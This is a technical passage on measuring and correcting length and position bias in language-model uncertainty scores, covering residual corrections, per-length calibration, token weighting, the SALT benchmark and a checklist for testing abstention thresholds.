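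## Correcting scores and checking them for bias

Most corrections for length bias adjust an uncertainty score after the model has written its answer. Some need only past answers, while others also need labels showing which were wrong. Position bias is harder to correct afterward, because the token probabilities may not reflect evidence that the model overlooked.

### Subtracting the length trend

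UNCERTAINTY-LINE, the method that Vashurin and colleagues proposed, has two versions. The unsupervised version needs past answers but no labels:

1. Compute the uncertainty score u and the length ℓ of each past answer.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length.
3. For each new answer, subtract the predicted score from the actual one and use the difference, or residual, as the new score.

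A positive residual means the model was less sure than usual for an answer of that length. The supervised version fits a second line that predicts quality from length, using labeled answers, and subtracts the predicted quality as well:

$$\hat{u} = \alpha \ell + \beta, \qquad \hat{q} = \delta \ell + \gamma, \qquad u_{\text{corrected}} = u - \hat{u} - \hat{q}$$

If quality falls with length, the second subtraction makes long answers look riskier again.

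On the GSM8K math problems, for example, the fitted mean token entropy of Llama 3.1 8B fell by 0.10 from the shortest solutions to the longest, and its accuracy fell by 0.28. Suppose the fitted lines start at an entropy of 0.30 and an accuracy of 0.70. The table shows two invented solutions, with length rescaled from 0 to 1.

| | Length 0.2 | Length 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.29 | 0.25 |
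| Entropy expected at that length | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Unsupervised score | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy expected at that length | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Supervised score | −0.63 | −0.45 |

Raw entropy makes the shorter solution look riskier, and both corrections reverse the order. The supervised correction also widens the gap from 0.02 to 0.19, and nearly all of the increase comes from the accuracy line.

Constants don't affect a ranking, so the supervised correction amounts to adding a fixed multiple of length, −(α + δ)ℓ, to the raw score. In the example, the multiple is 0.38. Its size depends on the units of the two lines. If the entropy values were twice as large, the accuracy trend would count for half as much relative to them. An operator with labels could instead fit the weights directly, using a regression that predicts errors from score and length.

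Vashurin and colleagues used the unsupervised version for translation and the supervised version for summaries and math. The table shows the prediction-rejection ratio of the best of seven scores before and after correction. Each translation column is an average over eight language pairs and uses a different automatic quality metric.

| Model | Translation, COMET | Translation, XCOMET | Translation, MetricX | XSum | GSM8K |
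|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 → 0.55 | 0.41 → 0.48 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.43 → 0.47 | 0.35 → 0.38 | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.35 → 0.38 | 0.39 → 0.40 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.47 → 0.49 | – | – |

The best corrected score beat the best raw score in 60 of the 72 translation comparisons, tied in 4 and lost in 8. Five of the losses were on Finnish-to-English, where the length-normalized score had almost no trend to remove. Corrected mean token entropy was best or tied for best in 22 of the 24 comparisons that used COMET.

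The summed score gained the most on translation, an average of 0.09 to 0.18 depending on the metric. It gained nothing on GSM8K, where both the score and the risk of error already rose with length. The length-normalized score and mean token entropy fell with length there, and they gained 0.09 and 0.08 respectively. A score based on word overlap between sampled answers hardly changed on any task except summarization, where it gained 0.03.

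The supervised version doesn't need many labels. With 500 labeled answers, chosen to cover the range of lengths evenly, the results on GSM8K and XSum stayed within 0.01 of those from the full set.

### Where a straight line fails

The unsupervised version discards useful information when long answers are riskier. Suppose a score exactly equals the probability of error, which is 20% for every short answer and 50% for every long one. The fitted line passes through both values, so every residual is zero and the corrected score can't separate the two groups.

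A line can also fail outside the lengths used to fit it. Suppose past answers had 10 to 80 tokens, and the fitted average surprisal was 0.30 − 0.002n for an answer of n tokens. For a 200-token answer, the line predicts −0.10, but average surprisal can't be negative. Even if the model assigned probability 1 to every token, the answer would have a residual of 0.10 and look more uncertain than a typical short one.

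The true trend may be a curve within the fitted range. *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly* (2026) studied diffusion models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Their confidence was artificially high for very short passages and fell most steeply there. A correction curve fitted to one model on code also worked for two other models and for ordinary text. This is encouraging for diffusion models, but left-to-right models differ even in the direction of the trend.

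Vashurin and colleagues also tried fitting curves instead of a straight line, and found no consistent benefit. For Llama's Czech-to-English translations, corrected mean token entropy had a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.58 with a straight line, 0.46 with a quadratic curve and 0.59 with a cubic one. The correction can also leave some of the trend in place. In one German-to-English example, the slope of mean token entropy shrank from −0.18 to −0.07.

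Subtracting a fitted line from the scores changes their average at each length but not their spread. In the earlier example, 4-token and 40-token answers had the same expected average surprisal, so the line would be flat and the correction would subtract the same amount from every score. If the threshold were lowered by that amount too, the system would still withhold 19% of the short answers and almost none of the long ones.

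### Separate thresholds and calibration by length

Calibrating each length group separately can correct both the average and the spread. An operator sorts labeled answers into groups by length and, within each group, picks the threshold that keeps the error rate of accepted answers below a target. Alternatively, the operator fits a curve for each group that converts the score into a probability of error, then applies Chow's rule to that probability with one threshold for all lengths.

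Each band needs its own labels. By the earlier calculation, an operator with five bands needs at least 44 accepted answers in each, all error-free, to certify an error rate below 10%.

Bands create sudden jumps as well. If one band ends at 100 tokens, adding two words to a 99-token answer can change the decision. A logistic regression avoids this by letting the estimated risk change smoothly with length:

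$$\log\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{correct})} = a + b\,u + c\,\ell + d\,u\ell$$

The last term lets the score's weight vary with length. This kind of regression still assumes a particular shape, so it can fail outside the range of lengths it was fitted on, just as a line can.

Seifi and colleagues tested a related method that chooses which score to use based on the answer's length. It uses three length bands and one extra pass through the model, either at a temperature of 1 or with a prompt asking whether the answer is true. This method came within 0.01 AUROC of the best single method for every type of answer. They then added another pass in which the model could decline to answer, and flagged every question it declined. With this pass, the method reached an AUROC of 0.81 on short answers, compared with 0.76 for the best single method, and averaged 0.79 over all benchmarks.

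The recipe improves ranking, but neither it nor the earlier experiments with group thresholds tested whether separate thresholds equalize risk at different lengths.

### Weighting tokens by their importance

An average gives "the" the same weight as a name. MARS (Meaning-Aware Response Scoring) and SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance) give more weight to tokens that matter more to the meaning. The token-level version of SAR, TokenSAR, deletes each token in turn and uses a sentence-similarity model, g, to measure how much the meaning changes:

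$$R_i = 1 - g(x \cup y,\; x \cup y \setminus y_i), \qquad U = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here x ∪ y is the prompt followed by the answer. The method needs no labels but requires a similarity calculation for every token.

Weighting reduces dilution but doesn't remove it. Suppose deleting a doubtful name changes the similarity by 0.42 and deleting any other token changes it by 0.02. The name has a probability of 0.30 and each other token has a probability of 0.95. In a 10-token answer, the name gets 70% of the weight and the score is 0.86, compared with 0.17 for a plain average. In a 40-token answer, the name's share falls to 35% and the score to 0.45. The weights must sum to one, so each additional minor token takes weight from the name.

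Vashurin and colleagues found that TokenSAR's scores fell with length in all 24 of their translation tests, with slopes from −0.18 to −0.03. On GSM8K, TokenSAR had the same slopes as the plain length-normalized score (−0.11 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma) and almost the same prediction-rejection ratios. Subtracting the length trend helped both scores about equally. Most words in a translation or a calculation matter, so weighting them may help less in these tasks than in short factual questions.

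In a long answer, deleting a wrong date may change the overall similarity no more than deleting "the". The weights then become nearly equal, and the method reduces to a plain average.

SentenceSAR applies the idea to whole sampled answers, giving more support to an answer when similar ones are also likely. Braun and colleagues tested it on three reasoning models and found an AUROC of 0.637 overall and 0.579 among answers of similar length. Mean token entropy, which needs no extra samples, scored 0.673 and 0.659.

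### Labels with several tokens

Even a choice from a fixed list can have a length bias if the labels have different numbers of tokens. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) showed this with Llama 3.1 8B on a task of sorting questions by topic. Multiplying the token probabilities made the model choose short labels such as "Sports" too often. Length normalization made it choose "Business & Finance" too often, because the remaining tokens are almost certain once the label has begun.

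Their correction, normalized contextual calibration, divides each label's length-normalized probability by the same quantity for inputs with no content, such as an empty string or "N/A":

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^{1/n}}{P(y \mid x_{\varnothing})^{1/n}}$$

Suppose an input raises the probability of "Sports" from 0.10 to 0.30 and that of "Business" from 0.05 to 0.10. The other two tokens in "Business & Finance" have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.98 in both cases. With length normalization, the geometric means are 0.30 for "Sports" and 0.45 for "Business & Finance", so the longer label ranks first. After calibration, the scores are 3.0 and 1.26, so "Sports" ranks first.

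The example also shows a remaining length effect. The input doubled the longer label's probability, but the label's score rose only to 1.26 because the formula takes a cube root. A one-token label whose probability doubled would score 2.

The method still improved classification substantially. The table shows macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results over labels, on a scale of 0 to 100. Each value is a mean over eight datasets, with five example answers in the prompt.

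| Model | Product | Length-normalized | Normalized and calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 54.7 | 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 48.7 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.7 | 45.7 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.5 | 57.6 | 64.5 |

Length normalization alone helped little. With calibration but no length normalization, the score for Llama 3.1 8B fell sharply to 15.4, because dividing by the tiny baseline probabilities of long labels made the model favor them regardless of the input. The full method reduced F1 on two datasets with only four or five labels, where the examples in the prompt already covered nearly every label. It also needs the probability of every label, which rules out most commercial services, and it doesn't apply to open-ended answers.

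A similar approach worked less well for questions about images. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that in one setting, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 26.6% when the correct option was the shorter one and 93.4% when it was the longer one. Length normalization and a correction for each option's baseline probability both helped when the correct option was shorter but hurt when it was longer. The average gain was small or negative.

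### Scoring each claim, and the SALT benchmark

Scoring claims separately prevents the average score for a long biography from hiding a doubtful date. One such method, LUQ, measures how strongly other sampled answers support each sentence or fact in the main answer. Luo and colleagues found that splitting the text into facts generally worked better than using whole sentences, but it needs many more model calls.

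If the system removes doubtful claims and shows the rest, it doesn't have to combine the claim scores. If it must accept or reject the whole answer, it has to combine them with a sum, an average or a maximum, and the same length problems return.

Tests of claim-level scores usually depend on a model to split the text and judge each part, and both steps introduce errors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids these errors with SALT, a benchmark of long tasks that each have exactly one right answer. The six main tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting a program's output and writing the complement of a DNA sequence. A program compares each item, such as a number in a matrix, with the correct item in the same position. The scores cover only the tokens of the final answer, not the reasoning.

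Across more than 50 models, token probabilities ranked whole lines significantly better than individual items. When Amit and colleagues compared items within the same answer, many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.70. Pooling items from all answers can hide this weakness, because a score may separate easy tasks from hard ones without identifying which items in an answer are wrong. Scoring smaller pieces therefore solves the dilution problem but may leave a weak signal in each piece.

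The summed log-probability ranked items better than the other scores, including averages. This may be because numbers with more digits usually have more tokens and more chances to be wrong, so length helps predict errors.

Amit and colleagues also found a conflict between calibration and ranking. Grouping scores into bins and replacing each score with the accuracy of its bin gave the smallest calibration error but worsened the ranking, because it made all the scores in a bin equal. Calibration by length band could have the same drawback if it uses wide score bins.

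Models that reason before answering made fewer errors on SALT, but their uncertainty scores separated wrong answers from correct ones less well. Their precision was 78% higher in relative terms than that of matching models without reasoning, while their AUROC was 23% lower. A more accurate model may therefore need a new uncertainty score as well as a new threshold.

SALT also helps separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes. In the DNA task, Amit and colleagues corrected or corrupted earlier items and had the model write the next one again. Earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, and the accuracy of the whole preceding answer mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten items. Length also lowered accuracy on its own, but 95% of that drop occurred within about the first 67 items. If ordinary answers follow a similar pattern, assuming that risk rises linearly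 with length would overstate the added risk of very long ones.

The strict matching by position probably exaggerates how errors build up in normal outputs. If a model skips one number early in a list, every later number is in the wrong place and can count as an error. Amit and colleagues tested a more flexible alignment and found that it changed the results on some tasks.

### Correcting for position

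Scoring only the answer tokens keeps thousands of reasoning tokens from diluting the score. This requires a marker between the reasoning and the answer, or a program that extracts the answer. Braun and colleagues used only the answer tokens to weight the samples for semantic entropy, and got an AUROC of 0.678 overall and 0.660 among responses of similar length. However, if the model copies a conclusion from its reasoning, the answer tokens may look certain even when the conclusion is wrong.

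Choosing the wrong token position can remove most of the signal. Another baseline from Braun and colleagues used the probability of the first generated token, which in a reasoning model usually begins the reasoning, and had an AUROC of only 0.533.

Their own score, U-Lens, measures how closely the model's internal state at the marker that ends the reasoning matches patterns linked to words such as "unclear" and "doubtful", then multiplies the result by the mean token entropy of the reasoning. It had the highest AUROC in their comparison, at 0.711 overall and 0.692 among responses of similar length. It needs no labels, but it requires access to the model's internal activations.

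For multiple-choice questions, an operator can ask the same question with the options in several orders and average the probabilities for each option's content, not its letter. With four options, four rotations put each one in every position once. Suppose the model gives "Lima" probabilities of 0.70, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.45 when that option is listed first, second, third and fourth. A system that answers when confidence is above 0.6 would answer if "Lima" came first, but not if it used the average of 0.50.

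Averaging over option orders needs one request per order. Rotating the options keeps most of them next to the same neighbors, so it doesn't cancel effects that depend on which option comes just before another. Options such as "all of the above" can't move freely.

Written answers to reordered passages may differ in wording, so their token probabilities can't be averaged directly. A program can instead group the answers by meaning and count them, as in semantic entropy. In the earlier refund example, a model might answer "14 days" for two passage orders and "30 days" for the third. The entropy over these answers is 0.64 nats, even if each answer had a low uncertainty score. Reordering doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake in every order. It can also change the meaning of a conversation or a series of contract amendments.

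These benefits follow from the arithmetic and from experiments showing that order affects answers. They don't establish how much averaging improves abstention in practice.

### A checking procedure

An operator can check a corrected or uncorrected score on a set of labeled answers. Some of these checks come from published experiments, and others follow from how thresholds work.

| Check | Warning sign | Basis |
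|---|---|---|
| Compare the score with length alone | The score is little better than length | Published |
| Compute AUROC within length bands | AUROC drops sharply | Published |
| Plot error among accepted answers by length | Error rates differ at the threshold in use | Reasoning; published for other kinds of groups |
| Shorten or expand answers without changing their content | The decision changes | Published for padded reasoning and for graders; reasoning for ordinary answers |
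| Reorder options or passages | The answer changes but uncertainty stays low | Published experiments; reasoning for routine use |
| Repeat after each model change | Any earlier result changes | Reasoning from differences between models |

Length alone can be a hard baseline to beat. Across eight models in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, its AUROC was 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended math problems and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. An uncertainty score with an AUROC of 0.80 could therefore do worse than token count on one task and clearly better on another.

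Braun and colleagues combined this comparison with the check within length bands. They divided the responses into ten bands of equal size, separately for each model and dataset. The table shows averages over three reasoning models and four benchmarks.

| Score | AUROC, all lengths | AUROC within bands |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR, summed | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.677 | 0.626 |
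| Length-normalized score | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |

TokUR beat mean token entropy overall but did much worse than it within length bands, so length accounted for much of TokUR's overall advantage. Controlling for length doesn't always lower a score's AUROC. For Magistral, one of the models, it raised the AUROC of mean token entropy from 0.608 to 0.626.

Length alone should have an AUROC close to 0.5 within the length bands. If it doesn't, the bands are too wide. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched correct and hallucinated answers by length and got AUROCs for length between 0.500 and 0.530. The check is impossible if nearly all answers have the same length. Agnimo and colleagues couldn't use it on one dataset because 99% of Llama 2 13B's responses reached the 256-token limit.

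Matching by length can also discard much of the data. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026), which tested methods for detecting unusual inputs, kept 91% of its sample on one task but only 30% on another. The results then apply mainly to lengths that both groups share. An operator can avoid discarding answers by measuring how much a score improves a prediction based on length. *UMAS* added its score to a regression that already included length and the summed log-probability, which raised the AUROC by an average of 0.041.

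The plot of errors by length is the most direct check of an abstention policy because it shows errors at the threshold the policy uses, whereas AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The plot should also show the share of answers accepted at each length, since a low error rate may come from withholding almost everything. Each length band needs enough accepted answers to estimate its error rate precisely. Three errors in 60 answers give an error rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%.

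To test the effect of length directly, the operator has to hold the content fixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which rate answers during training, by shortening and lengthening math answers while keeping them correct. An older model scored long answers higher, while some newer ones scored them lower. *Penalizing Length* (2025) compared translations of equal quality and found that automatic metrics underrated them more as they got longer.

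Applying this test to token probabilities takes more care, because the model may assign a rewritten answer a lower probability just for using different words than it would have generated. Comparing the original with a paraphrase of the same length shows how much of the change comes from wording. For scores based on sampling, the operator can ask for both brief and detailed answers and keep the pairs that make the same claims. The most useful result is the share of pairs in which the system shows one version and withholds the other.

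The position check works best when the operator knows which passage contains the answer. The operator can then place that passage first, in the middle and last to see whether accuracy changes and whether the uncertainty score changes with it. If accuracy falls but uncertainty doesn't rise, as with Llama's German answers, no threshold on that score will reliably catch the problem.

The operator has to label new answers after switching to a new model, or after changing the prompt, token limit or temperature in a way that alters the answers. A correction based on length may need replacing even when the underlying score still works. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, the AUROC of the summed log-probability improved on new datasets for six of the eight models, even though length itself transferred poorly.
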